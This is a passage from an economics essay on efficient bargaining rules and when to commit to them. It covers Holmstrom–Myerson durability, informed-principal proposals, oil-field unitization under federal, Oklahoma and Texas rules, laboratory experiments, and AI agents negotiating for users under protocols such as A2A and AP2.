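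Segal and Whinston's *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* explains why efficient bargaining fails more often under sole ownership than under shared ownership. In many settings, efficient bargaining is impossible if each party has some type that could stay away without changing the efficient outcome. A buyer with value 0 and a seller with value 1 are such types. A half-owner has no such type, because the efficient outcome never leaves the asset divided.

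When an object cannot be shared, one party can hold an option to take it at a fixed price. In the uniform example, the best price is 1/2, which reduces the subsidy needed for efficient trade from 1/6 to 1/24. An option priced close to 0 or 1 leads to worse bargaining than outright ownership by one party, so a less extreme division of rights is not always an improvement.

Good starting shares make efficient trade possible, but the parties still have to use an efficient rule. In Mylovanov and Tröger's *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, one party proposes the terms after learning her own value, and a lottery decides who gets the object if the two don't agree. Her best proposal combines a participation fee, an option to buy the other party out and a chance of resale. The parties always trade under this proposal, but the object sometimes goes to the one who values it less. Partners who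 want the full benefit of divided ownership should therefore agree on the buyout rule when they agree on the shares.

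## Whether the rule survives once the parties are informed

Parties who commit to a rule before their private information arrives can still replace it afterward if they all agree. Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule *durable* if informed parties would never vote unanimously to replace it, whatever their types and whatever the alternative. They show by example that a rule can be incentive-efficient without being durable.

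### A rule that informed players vote out

In the example, two players have to choose A, B or C and cannot pay each other. Player 1 is type 1a or 1b, player 2 is type 2a or 2b, and the four combinations are equally likely. The payoffs are as follows:

| | Type 1a | Type 1b | Type 2a | Type 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **B** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 9 | 0 | −8 |

To get the largest total payoff, the players should choose A whenever player 1 is type 1a. If he is type 1b, they should choose C if player 2 is type 2a and B if player 2 is type 2b. This would give them a total of 5.5 on average, but it is not incentive compatible. Type 2a would expect 1 from telling the truth and 1.5 from claiming to be 2b, because lying changes the choice from C to B when player 1 is type 1b. The rule below removes this incentive to lie by choosing B instead of A when the players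 are types 1a and 2b.

| | Player 2 reports 2a | Player 2 reports 2b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 reports 1a** | A | B |
| **Player 1 reports 1b** | C | B |

Type 2a now expects 1 whether she lies or not. The average total is 5, the most any incentive-compatible rule can achieve, so the rule is incentive-efficient both ex ante and at the interim date.

Suppose a neutral outsider now proposes that the players simply choose A. Each player secretly votes yes or no, and the proposal replaces the rule only if both vote yes. Because neither player made the proposal, it reveals nothing about their types. Serrano and Vohra (2005) explain in *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games* that this vote also represents more complicated procedures, as long as each player can anonymously veto the change at the outset.

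| | Type 1a | Type 1b | Type 2a | Type 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected payoff under the rule** | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Payoff from A** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Only type 1b votes no, so the players unanimously drop the rule whenever player 1 is type 1a. Before the vote, player 2 did not know player 1's type, so it was not common knowledge that they both preferred A. She learns the type when player 1 votes yes.

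The prospect of the vote also damages the rule when the vote fails. If type 2a expects the vote, she does better to report that she is type 2b. The lie doesn't change her payoff when player 1 is type 1a, since the players will choose A anyway, and it gets her B instead of C when he is type 1b. Type 1b's expected payoff then falls from 6.5 to 4, and the players' average total payoff falls from 5 to 4.5. Before learning his type, player 1 would therefore want a contract that rules out later votes.

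### What makes a rule durable

Holmstrom and Myerson prove that efficient durable rules exist. In the example, one such rule chooses A whenever player 1 is type 1a and B when the players are types 1b and 2b. When they are types 1b and 2a, it chooses between A and C by coin toss. The average total is 4.625, which is 0.375 less than under the best rule the players could have followed if they had been unable to vote.

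This rule survives because each player does best to be honest even if they know the other's type. A failed vote may reveal player 1's type, but type 2a still has no reason to lie, since she expects 1 from the coin toss and would get 1 from B. Anyone can therefore veto a proposal without losing what they would have got under the rule. Any change that passes must leave every type at least as well off as before, and if the rule is incentive-efficient, no such change can make anyone better off. The first rule lacked this protection because type 2a was honest only while she was unsure about player 1's type.

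A useful test of durability has to consider how people would vote if their votes counted, because everyone voting no is always an equilibrium. A player who expects the other to vote no cannot change the result by voting yes. Serrano and Vohra use a stricter test, which they call resilience. A rule fails it if any vote on an alternative has an equilibrium in which the alternative wins and makes someone better off. In one of their examples, a rule survives every ordinary vote but fails when a mediator first collects the players' reports and calls a vote only for certain combinations of types.

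The 5/6 plan for Myerson's two traders does well by these standards. Only strong traders would vote to switch to the 1/2 plan, so the change would pass only when both traders are strong. Two strong traders make no deal under either plan. A proposal that let a weak seller always sell to a strong buyer for slightly under $20 would fail because a weak buyer would also vote yes to get the low price, and the seller would lose more on those sales than he gained on the others.

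### Refusal and leakage

A vote conveys information only if some types would vote the other way. Dutta and Vohra (2001), in *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core*, treat a person's claim to be a certain type as credible if the person would prefer the new contract if the claim were true but not if it were false. Type 1a's support for A is credible in this sense because type 1b would be worse off under A.

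Serrano and Vohra give an example in which the claim is not credible. In a case with figures that fit their assumptions, a seller knows whether an item is good or worthless, and the buyer considers the two equally likely. A good item is worth $60 to the seller and $100 to the buyer. If the item is good, both would gain from a sale at $80, but the owner of a worthless item would vote for that sale too. The item is worth $50 to the buyer on average, so he will not pay the $60 or more that the owner of a good one requires, and they make no deal.

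If the buyer and seller had met before the seller learned the item's quality, they could have agreed on a sale at $40 whatever the quality. The item would then have been worth $30 on average to the seller and $50 to the buyer, so each would have expected to gain $10. Once the seller knows the quality, the owner of a good item refuses to sell for $40. A seller who is willing to sell at that price reveals that the item is worthless, so the buyer refuses too. A contract that binds them both before the seller learns the quality prevents either from refusing later.

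The obstacles can also occur separately. In the voting example, neither player can leave and a single no vote keeps the old rule, so the only problem is what the vote reveals. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem depends only on the parties' ability to refuse, and it holds even for procedures that keep every report secret.

Crawford found that, under at least one set of rules for choosing a mechanism, parties who contract after observing their private information can reach the same incentive-efficient results as parties who committed beforehand. Information leaked while they bargain over the mechanism need not prevent this.

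A simple procedure shows how this is possible. Each party writes down a mechanism, and a third party enforces it if the two match. If they differ, both parties suffer a very bad outcome. When each party expects the other to write down the same mechanism, every type does so, and neither party learns anything about the other's private information from the match.

The penalty for a mismatch is essential. Under the fully efficient contract for Myerson's traders, a strong trader expects to lose $2.50. If a mismatch only meant no trade, a strong trader would write down something else and lose nothing. Even with a procedure that prevents leakage, late contracting can therefore match early commitment on efficient trade only if the parties cannot fall back on keeping what they have.

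### When an informed party proposes the terms

In many negotiations, one party proposes a mechanism and the other tries to infer why she chose it. Myerson introduced this problem, known as the *informed principal* problem, in 1983. He observed that a proposer's choice of mechanism need not reveal anything, because all her types can propose the same one and the mechanism can use her information after the other party has agreed. This keeps the proposal from revealing her information, but the other party can still reject it if they expect to lose from it.

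Different types of proposer prefer different contracts, but Mylovanov and Tröger prove that an informed proposer can still obtain the contract she would have chosen before learning her type, in an equilibrium where all her types propose it. The proof assumes that types are independent, that each party's payoff depends only on its own type, and that the parties can pay each other. The result generally fails without payments.

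If the seller makes the proposal in Myerson's example, the contract is a take-it-or-leave-it price of $100, which only a weak buyer pays. A weak seller expects $50 and a strong one $10, for an average of $30. Both types of seller propose the same price, so the buyer learns nothing from it.

This is the seller's best contract ex ante only among those that satisfy the interim participation constraint, which Mylovanov and Tröger impose on every party in an earlier version of the paper. The seller's $30 is the most he can expect if an informed buyer may refuse. If both traders signed before learning their types and neither could leave, he could propose the fully efficient contract with an entry fee and take the entire $35. He therefore needs to sign early only to get the additional $5.

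Hiding one's type can be very valuable when each party owns part of the asset. Suppose two partners own half each. The proposer values the whole asset at either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and her partner's value is uniform between 0 and 1. If he knows that her value is 0, her best offer is to sell him her half for 1/4. He accepts if his value is above 1/2, so she expects to gain 1/8. If he knows that her value is 1, her best offer is to buy his half for 1/4, which also gives her an expected gain of 1/8.

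If the partner does not know the proposer's value, she can propose a contract that lets her decide, after he signs, whether to buy his half or sell him hers. The price is 1/4 either way. If his value is v, he gains v/2 − 1/4 when she sells and loses the same amount when she buys. He thinks the two are equally likely, so he breaks even on average whatever his value and is just willing to sign. The asset always goes to whoever values it more, and the proposer gains 1/4, twice as much as when he knows her value.

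The partners can sign this contract after learning their own values, but it still requires some commitment. Once one partner announces her choice, the other regrets signing if he has to sell an asset he values highly or buy one he values little. The contract therefore works only if he is willing to sign before he learns her type and cannot leave afterward.

Mylovanov and Tröger suggest that their result may explain why people do not always write complete long-term contracts, since a proposer who can make the offer later loses nothing by waiting. This explanation applies only where the other party could refuse the offer whether it came early or late. If signing early would have taken away the other party's right to refuse later, the proposer loses by waiting.

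### Reviving a canceled sale

Early commitment also has to survive any changes that both parties want after using the rule. A fully efficient contract leaves no such changes, because the object already belongs to whoever values it more. Suppose a strong seller has just had to sell an object he values at $80 to a weak buyer for $75. He would pay up to $80 to get it back, but the buyer values it at $100 and would not sell it for that. The danger to an efficient contract is therefore one side leaving without the other's consent.

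An incentive-compatible rule that blocks some worthwhile sales has the opposite problem. Two weak traders always trade under the 5/6 plan, so when it cancels a deal, a weak seller can work out that the buyer is strong, even if the mediator keeps the reports confidential. The object is worth nothing to him and $20 to her, so both would gain from a sale at slightly less than $20.

If the traders expect to revive these deals at about the original price, weak traders have the same reason to lie as when a court orders the sales. If two traders who both claim to be strong make no deal, each weak trader lies 20% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. The traders then miss a worthwhile sale in 11% of encounters, compared with 8.3% under the original plan, and their average joint gain falls from $33.33 to $32.

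Reviving a canceled deal benefits both traders at the time, but expecting to revive deals makes them worse off on average. They would therefore want to rule out revivals when they sign the contract. This is difficult because a court usually hears about a broken contract only if one of the parties complains. A canceled sale is more likely to stay canceled when the good is perishable or the opportunity to trade disappears quickly.

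### Rules that survive renegotiation

Evans and Reiche (2013), in *Mechanism Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation*, distinguish between *interim* renegotiation, which takes place before the parties use the mechanism, and *ex post* renegotiation, afterwards. Durability concerns interim renegotiation. They cite several papers on ex post renegotiation, where a mechanism generally passes the test if the parties would never vote unanimously to exchange its outcome for another. The fully efficient trading contract passes this test, but the 5/6 plan fails it.

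Evans and Reiche study a different procedure, in which one party makes the new offer. An outside planner designs the mechanism, and only one of the two parties has private information. After they use it, the uninformed party can propose a new mechanism, and the informed party can accept it or keep the original outcome. For example, the planner could be a firm's headquarters, which sets a price schedule for its sales staff. The staff may then be tempted to offer customers a discount.

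Suppose every customer values a first unit at $10, and a second unit is worth $9 to keen customers and $4 to the rest. Each unit costs the firm $2. Headquarters charges $10 for the first unit and $9 for the second, and intends to sell two units to keen customers and one to everyone else. If customers ordered as intended, the salesperson would offer a second unit for $4 to everyone who had ordered one. Keen customers would anticipate this and order only one unit at first to get the discount.

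In equilibrium, some keen customers order a single unit at first. The salesperson can then earn $7 by selling a second unit to a keen customer for $9, or $2 by selling one to any customer for $4. Offering the original $9 price again is at least as profitable as offering $4 if at least two in seven single-unit orders come from keen customers. The keen customers then buy their second unit for $9, and everyone ends up with what headquarters intended. The schedule survives, even though it blocks a worthwhile sale to every less keen customer, because the salesperson can no longer tell from a single-unit order whether the customer is keen.

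This works only if enough customers are keen. If they made up a fifth of all customers, the salesperson would offer the discount even if all of them had ordered one unit. Evans and Reiche prove a general version for a continuous range of types. Apart from technical details, the planner's rule has to meet three conditions:

- The quantity must rise with the customer's type, but not too steeply.
- The most eager type must get the efficient quantity, and nobody may get more than is efficient.
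- Every type must get at least as much as the uninformed party would have sold without the planner's mechanism.

A rule that meets these conditions produces the same final result whether or not the parties can renegotiate. The planner can use the ordinary incentive-compatible mechanism and does not need to know the probability of each type.

Leakage is harder to contain when both sides have private information and can reconsider. Green and Laffont (1987), in *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem*, consider two potential partners deciding whether to start a joint venture. Each has evidence about the venture's prospects that matters to both. They exchange non-binding messages, then sign a contract or walk away. A rule survives only if neither would want to change their message after seeing the other's.

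Completely honest messages usually reveal too much to meet this condition. A partner with mildly discouraging evidence may be content to go ahead until he learns exactly how discouraging the other's evidence is. Coarse messages, which reveal only the range each partner's evidence falls in, work better, but they also make the decision less responsive to what the partners know. Green and Laffont show that the surviving rules can have essentially only two results, and that a staircase-shaped boundary separates the combinations of evidence that lead to each. These rules are a small subset of the incentive-compatible ones.

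### Side contracts in larger groups

With three or more parties, some can break away without the others' consent. Dutta and Vohra consider groups whose members can leave an agreement and trade among themselves, and who share information only when their claims are credible. They find that in some economies every incentive-compatible contract is vulnerable to at least one such group. Holmstrom and Myerson's existence theorem does not cover this case, because their vote requires everyone to agree to the change.

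Hospitals and medical graduates face a similar problem. In the United States, a clearing house collects their preferences and assigns graduates to training posts. Before it existed, students received offers two years before starting work. In *The (Non)-Existence of Stable Mechanisms in Incomplete Information Environments*, Arnosti, Immorlica and Lucier (2015) ask whether any clearing house can prevent participants from signing binding contracts with each other beforehand. They assume that nobody can pay for a better match, and that people sign a side contract only if it raises their chance of getting a partner of some rank or better without lowering that chance for any other rank.

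Even under this demanding standard, every clearing house is vulnerable to side contracts among groups when participants are uncertain about each other's preferences. Some can withstand contracts between a single hospital and a single graduate, but only if participants know their own preferences. A clearing house that resists side contracts before anyone knows their preferences, whatever the probabilities of those preferences, will also resist them once they do, but the reverse is not true.

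A party that has not yet learned its type is easier to bring into a mechanism, but also easier for someone else to sign up first. An early agreement in a large group therefore holds only if the members give up their freedom to make side contracts as well as their freedom to leave.

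## Evidence from oil fields: agreements made before and after drilling

American oil companies often hold leases on the same underground reservoir. They can agree to share it before anyone has drilled, or after each firm has learned what lies under its own land. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) compared federal rules that encouraged early agreement with rules in Oklahoma and Texas that allowed only late agreement. Firms agreed far more often under the federal rules, although timing was not the only difference.

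### Why firms on a shared field waste oil

Oil moves underground, and under American law it belongs to whoever pumps it out. A firm that waits may lose oil to a neighbor, so firms drill too many wells and pump too fast. This lowers the pressure that pushes oil to the surface. Gas then separates from the oil, making the oil harder to move, and some of the oil stays trapped for good.

*Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) describes the Hendrick field in West Texas, where competing firms drilled one well for every 10 acres, at $57,000 per well, although one for every 80 acres would have drained the field quickly.

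Under *unitization*, a single firm operates the whole field and all the leaseholders share the costs and revenue, so none of them has a reason to race to extract the oil. A 1957 industry estimate put recovery at 44% of the oil in fully unitized fields and 39% in partially unitized ones. On a small field of 100 million barrels, the difference was worth more than $15 million at the time. The gain over unrestrained competition could be much larger, and a trade journal estimated in the 1940s that early unitization would raise recovery two to five times in fields driven by dissolved gas. Yet by 1947, firms had fully unitized only 12 of about 3,000 American fields.

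### What drilling reveals

Before drilling, a firm knows little more about its own lease than about its neighbors' leases. Once it drills a well, it learns about the rock nearby. Its engineers interpret the results in their own way, and other firms may not trust its production records. The firms also have only one chance to set the shares, because once the operator has closed some wells and started injecting water or gas into others, nobody can tell which lease a barrel of oil came from.

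Suppose two firms hold equal acreage and each lease is equally likely to be rich or poor, independently of the other. Working alone, a firm earns $70 million from a rich lease and $10 million from a poor one. Joint operation would raise the field's total earnings by a quarter. If the firms agree before drilling to share equally, each expects $50 million instead of $40 million. But a firm that already knows its lease is rich expects only $68.75 million from an equal share, so it refuses. It would accept a larger share, but a firm with a poor lease could claim to have a rich one and demand the same.

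Firms negotiating over developed fields ran into this problem repeatedly. On the Prentice field in West Texas, firms' estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped delay agreement for nine years. On the Slaughter field, also in West Texas, firms failed to unitize all 71,000 acres and ended up with 28 subunits. To stop oil from crossing subunit boundaries, they drilled 427 water-injection wells that a single unit would not have needed, at a total cost of about $156 million.

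Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil field unitization*, studied seven negotiations, which took between four and nine years. Five produced only partial units.

Agreement becomes easier again late in a field's life, when production has revealed what most leases are worth and the firms' estimates converge. But by then the field has lost much of its pressure, and the firms have paid for the extra wells.

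### Rules for federal land, Oklahoma and Texas

On federal land, firms usually formed a unit within six months of identifying a promising rock formation, before anyone had found oil. They divided costs and revenue by acreage. As drilling proved that some areas held oil, the government separated these from the unproven areas, and only firms with leases in the proven areas shared the revenue. A firm that thought the operator was neglecting its lease could drill there itself. If it found recoverable oil, it could demand to be included and collect a multiple of its drilling costs.

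Oklahoma and Texas allowed unitization only on developed land. Oklahoma could force every leaseholder to join once firms with 63% of the acreage agreed, a threshold it had lowered from 85% in 1951. Texas required unanimity. Libecap and Wiggins used Wyoming, which is largely federal land, to measure the effect of the federal rules.

| | Wyoming (federal rules) | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
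| **When firms could unitize** | From exploration onward | After development | After development |
| **Consent required** | A majority | 63% by acreage | Everyone |
| **Share of output from fieldwide units, 1948** | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| **Share in 1960** | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| **Share in 1975** | 82% | 38% | 20% |

Older fields are easier to unitize and larger ones are harder, so Libecap and Wiggins adjusted for average field size and for how far each state had depleted its reserves. They estimated that in 1975 the unitized share was 59 percentage points higher under the federal rules than it would have been under Texas's rules, and 14 points higher under Oklahoma's. Using average conditions for the whole period, they estimated differences of 58 and 37 points.

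The starting figures exaggerate the effect of timing. Texas antitrust law effectively banned unitization until 1949, which helps explain the state's zero. In Wyoming, firms did not unitize the largest field, Salt Creek, until 1939, 22 years after its discovery, so part of the state's 58% in 1948 probably came from an agreement made after discovery. Wyoming's later rise to 82% is better evidence, because firms typically unitized fields discovered after about 1940 before discovery.

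### How much of the gap is due to timing

The voting rule mattered. In a random sample of 261 unitized fields in Oklahoma, 51% had less than unanimous approval, so many of them would probably have failed or shrunk under Texas's rule. But Oklahoma could also override holdouts, and its unitized share in 1975 was still less than half of Wyoming's, so the voting rule cannot explain most of the gap between those two states.

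Some of Texas's low unitization rate did no harm, because a field's sole operator has nobody to negotiate with. MacDonald, in *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization Legislation*, sampled about 300 fields in each state and found that a single operator controlled the whole field in 65% of the Texas cases and 18% of the Oklahoma ones. This matters less for large fields, few of which had a sole operator. Among the rest, firms had unitized only about half in Texas, compared with 91% in Oklahoma.

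The federal government was also the landlord and earned royalties, so it gained when firms produced oil efficiently. It rewarded firms for unitizing by letting leases in a unit last as long as the unit did, and by not counting those leases toward the limit on how much federal land a firm could lease in one state. Federal leases were also large, so fewer parties had to agree.

The number of parties can greatly affect whether they reach an agreement, even when the timing is the same. The neighboring Yates and Hendrick fields in West Texas were discovered about a month apart. Six firms operated on Yates, where one or two dominated, and they agreed to limit output within two months. Hendrick had 18 firms, none of them dominant, and they never completed a private agreement.

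Small firms were the main opponents of unitization in Oklahoma and Texas. Both states gave them exemptions from well-spacing rules and based their output quotas heavily on the number of wells. In the Texas town of Kilgore, one 1-acre lot had 27 producing wells. A firm with a tiny lease knew before drilling that it would benefit from these rules, and that sharing revenue by acreage would take the benefit away. Early agreement might therefore have failed in Texas even if the law had allowed it, because ignorance of the geology is not enough to secure agreement when a firm already knows that it has some other advantage.

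The same opposition also shaped the laws. Small firms blocked compulsory unitization in Texas for decades, and in Oklahoma they won a requirement that firms wait to unitize until a field was fully developed. Because the states' rules depended partly on how strongly local firms opposed unitization, the comparison is far from a controlled experiment.

The best evidence that timing mattered comes from older federal fields, which firms had developed before forming a unit. These fields had the same landlord, and unitizing brought the same exemption from the acreage limit. Yet negotiations dragged on and often failed, as in Oklahoma and Texas. Libecap and Wiggins base this finding on the government's files and do not report a failure rate. The finding suggests that the landlord's incentives were not enough without early agreement, but it does not show how many of the 59 percentage points are due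 to timing.

### Fixed shares and later disputes

The exploratory units used a much simpler contract than the expected-externality payments that make efficient trade possible. Firms shared in proportion to their acreage, and nobody had to report what they thought a lease was worth. This worked because having a single operator is best whichever lease turns out to be richest, just as splitting a disputed prize was better than fighting over it whichever party was stronger.

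The federal contract adjusted to new information, but only to drilling results that others could check. The oil evidence therefore supports agreeing early to a simple rule, much as setting ownership shares early can make later bargaining easier. It does not test whether firms would report their private values honestly or make the payments that a more complex mechanism would require.

Smith and Libecap (1999), in *The Self-Enforcing Provisions of Oil and Gas Unit Operating Agreements*, examined 60 contracts from the United States and Canada to see whether such agreements keep working. In 47 of them, each firm's share of the costs matched its share of the output, at least within each phase of production. A firm with matching shares gains only when the field as a whole becomes more profitable, so it has little reason to obstruct useful investment. Smith and Libecap report that firms seldom tried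 to force a renegotiation, even when their position on the field would have let them disrupt production. Because the study grouped contracts by how they divided costs and output, it does not show whether those signed before drilling lasted better than those signed afterward.

Fields with separate pockets of oil and gas were the main exception. Alaska's Prudhoe Bay field was discovered in 1968, but the firms did not complete their first agreement until 1977. They could not agree on how much the gas was worth, so they set separate shares for the oil and gas areas of the reservoir. BP received 51% of production from the oil area and 14% from the gas area. Firms with more oil then had different interests from firms with more gas, and years of costly disputes followed.

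Prestige, as well as private information, was an obstacle to agreement at Prudhoe Bay. MacDonald notes that neither BP nor Atlantic Richfield would let the other be the sole operator of North America's largest oil field, so each ran part of it.

Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, argue that a field containing both oil and gas may have no unitization plan that benefits every owner, in which case compulsory unitization would unavoidably harm at least one of them. A failed negotiation therefore does not always mean that the owners missed a deal that would have benefited them all.

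### Choosing a rule in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can hold the landlord, the voting rule and the number of parties constant. In *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*, Wiggins, Hackett and Battalio (1991) ran a bargaining experiment modeled on oil fields to study how imperfect information affects whether people reach agreement and what shares they agree on. They concluded that their results fit the field evidence.

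Hoffmann and Renes (2022), in *Flip a coin or vote?*, varied the date of the choice directly. Their 150 participants worked in groups of three, and each group had to decide whether to carry out a project. In one version, the project was worth −€3, −€1, €1 or €3 to each member, with equal probability. Before deciding, each participant chose between two of four possible rules:

- majority voting
- expected-externality payments
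- a coin toss
- no project at all

The computer then applied one randomly selected member's choice. Participants chose a rule before learning their own values in the first 12 rounds and after learning them in the last six.

Before they knew their values, a large majority of participants preferred voting or the payment rule to having no project. In the version described above, 88% chose voting over no project and 77% chose the payment rule over no project. Once they knew their values, participants who would lose from the project strongly preferred to rule it out. In other versions, some participants had values of −€7 or −€2, and all of them ruled out the project whenever they could. Participants with positive values rarely ruled it out.

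The uninformed rounds always came first, so participants had more experience when they chose with information. Experience alone is unlikely to explain the change, since the participants who switched to no project were mainly those with negative values. The experiment also measured individual preferences, because participants didn't need each other's consent. A veto would have made the change much more damaging, because when half the possible values are negative, there is a 7/8 chance that at least one of three members opposes the project.

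The results also fit Segal and Whinston's argument for choosing a different fallback. When the alternative was a coin toss, most informed participants preferred voting or the payment rule, including those who disliked the project. This pattern was less consistent than the preference for having no project, and even a few exceptions could block a change that needs everyone's consent.

The payment rule worked less well in practice than in theory, and participants did not always report their values honestly. In the version with values from −€3 to €3, it produced an average group gain of €1.18, less than the €1.59 predicted by theory and the €1.34 produced by majority voting. The payment rule did better than voting in the other three versions, in which one value was €7 or −€7, because voting ignores how strongly people feel. Participants' choices between rules followed the gains they experienced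 more closely than the gains predicted by theory. People who choose a rule before learning their values may therefore reasonably prefer a simple one if they doubt that others will report honestly.

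## AI developers fixing bargaining rules at design time

A company that builds AI agents could fix a bargaining rule before the people its agents will represent know what they want to buy or sell. Oil firms that agreed to share a field before drilling committed later than this, but they were committing themselves. The developer would be acting for users, who bear the gains and losses and can switch to another agent. Early agreement makes efficient trade possible only when the people who may lose by it commit before they learn their private information, so it is not enough for the developer to commit without that information.

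### Who knows what, and when

| | What the developer knows | What the user knows |
|---|---|---|
| **When the developer trains the agent** | Which side its agents will mostly serve, and perhaps the odds of different values | Usually nothing about the deals to come |
| **When the user adopts the agent** | Who its customers are | The need that prompted the choice, and roughly what else may follow |
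| **When a negotiation opens** | No more than before, unless it reads the user's instructions | What this deal is worth to them |

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude, its AI model, bargained for 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for individual agents, which struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without consulting anyone. Every participant had therefore thought about prices before the agents met. Participants could not step in once the bargaining began, but customers of a commercial service usually can.

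Suppose a developer builds the fully efficient contract for Myerson's two types into its agents. Two weak traders trade at $50, and a weak trader makes $25 on a deal with a strong one. If both users commit before they know their types, they expect a combined $35. But a strong seller, who already knows that the object is worth $80 to him, expects to lose $2.50, so he picks a different agent. If strong buyers do the same, only deals between two weak traders remain. These are worth $100 each and occur in a quarter of encounters, so the expected total falls to $25. The best plan that traders would accept after learning their types yields $33.33.

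Even the $25 total requires the developer to adjust the prices once the strong types have left. Under the original prices, a weak buyer who knows that every remaining seller is weak can claim to be strong and pay $25 instead of $50. If both traders falsely claim to be strong, the sale doesn't happen. In the symmetric equilibrium, each lies half the time, and the total falls to $18.75.

### Users who make many deals

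A company that buys parts all year will be strong in some negotiations and weak in others, so it can judge an agent by its average result. If its deals are split evenly between the two, it gets $17.50 per deal from the efficient contract and $16.67 from the best voluntary plan. If it expects to be strong in a share k of its deals, while its counterparts are still evenly split, it gets 37.50 − 40k per deal from the efficient contract and 33.33 × (1 − k) from the voluntary plan. It prefers the efficient contract as long as k is below 5/8.

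It would still like to drop out of the deals in which it turns out to be strong, like the seller who secretly had the object appraised before signing.

A subscription fee could remove this temptation. Each user pays $2.50 in advance for every deal they expect to make. Like a buyer who pays for a half share at signing, users cover the losses before anyone knows who will bear them. A strong trader now breaks even on a deal with a weak one instead of losing $5, and whenever two weak traders meet, the developer uses the fees to pay each of them $10. Strong traders then expect $0 and weak ones $40, so nobody gains by leaving after paying, and weak traders still have no reason to lie. After the fee, each user averages $17.50 again.

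The developer would have to watch for collusion, since a weak and a strong trader could both report that they are weak and share the $20. The fee also works only if users stay evenly split between weak and strong. Companies that expect to be strong in most of their deals won't subscribe, and once more than half of the remaining traders are weak, lying becomes profitable.

Developers would also disagree about how to share the gains, because each knows which side it serves. In the uniform example, a company that builds agents for shoppers would want the flat part of the payment to be 1/6, which gives buyers the whole surplus, while one that builds agents for shops would want 1/3, which gives it all to sellers. Neither company has private information that would obstruct an agreement. A developer whose users buy as often as they sell has no stake in the figure, so both sides might trust it to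 write the rule.

### What agent protocols fix

Since 2025, companies have published several standards for AI agents that deal with one another. These mostly cover how agents identify themselves, exchange messages and prove that they are authorized to spend a user's money.

Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that each agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to find it and give it tasks. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* lists Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and Salesforce among the supporters. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that A2A governs how messages travel but does nothing to ensure that a negotiation's result is efficient, or even that it leaves both sides better off.

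AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers authority to pay. Before an agent shops alone, the user signs a *mandate*, a digital document that limits what the agent may buy. The agent later signs for a particular purchase, and the merchant checks that it is within the limits. Both sides can use the signed documents as evidence in a dispute. The merchant remains responsible for prices, and the specification does not cover the rest of the commercial exchange. An earlier AP2 document predicts that agents will take over price negotiation, among many other tasks.

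AP2 recommends that such a mandate expire as soon as the task allows. This protects users from misbehaving agents, but it also means that users sign at the interim stage, after they know what they want.

Developers could still add a bargaining rule, because AP2 lets them define new kinds of limits and a procedure for checking them. The two-type contract would fit easily, since it requires payment only when there is a sale. The expected-externality payment would be harder to fit, because it sometimes requires a buyer to pay without getting anything, and AP2 ties every payment to a purchase.

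In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), the "negotiation" stage means choosing a protocol version and a set of features. Shopify's *Agent profiles and UCP negotiation* describes the outcome as the overlap between what the agent declares and what the shop supports. *AGTP-Commerce* (Hood, 2026) proposes a standard message format for transactions between agents and leaves payment to other services. The Concordia Protocol, a small open project, does cover bargaining. It gives the parties a signed transcript and never requires an agent to reveal its limit price.

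The Agent Negotiation Protocol comes closest to a rule for dividing gains. According to the blog post *Can Autonomous Agents Negotiate Prices Without Exposing Their Secrets?* (2026), the buyer's agent proposes a price, and the seller's agent accepts it, rejects it or makes a counter-offer that converges on a midpoint. If that means the midpoint between the two sides' prices, the protocol has the same flaw as splitting the difference, because a buyer can lower the midpoint by proposing a lower price.

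### How agents divide the gains without a rule

Where no rule applies, the split depends on how the models bargain. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,000 negotiations among five models released in 2025. Each agent had a secret limit price, and every pairing bargained over the same 600 products. A price acceptable to both sides existed for 400 of the products but not for the other 200.

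Agents closed between 86% and 98% of the worthwhile deals, depending on the model and its role. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles, taking 47% of the gains as a buyer and 77% as a seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own limit and then conceded quickly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer and had the smallest share of the gains (24%) and the lowest deal rate.

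The high deal rates do not contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that each trader follows the best available strategy. They are also hard to compare with the uniform example, because many buyers' limits were far above the sellers', leaving plenty of room for agreement.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) compared the behavior of nine models in 9,840 negotiations with a theoretical equilibrium. A buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. When delay was costly, the extra rounds used up 21% to 34% of the possible gains.

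The split of the gains between buyer and seller was more closely related to which company had built the model than to the model's general ability. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Developers therefore already influence the split at design time, probably without meaning to.

In two of the four parallel runs of Project Deal, Anthropic randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Participants rated deals made by the two models as equally fair.

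A fixed rule would remove most of the advantage of having a better bargainer, so people with the strongest agents have a reason to reject it. The small oil firms in Texas were in a similar position, because they knew the existing rules favored them even without knowing what lay under their land.

### Whether models keep to a rule

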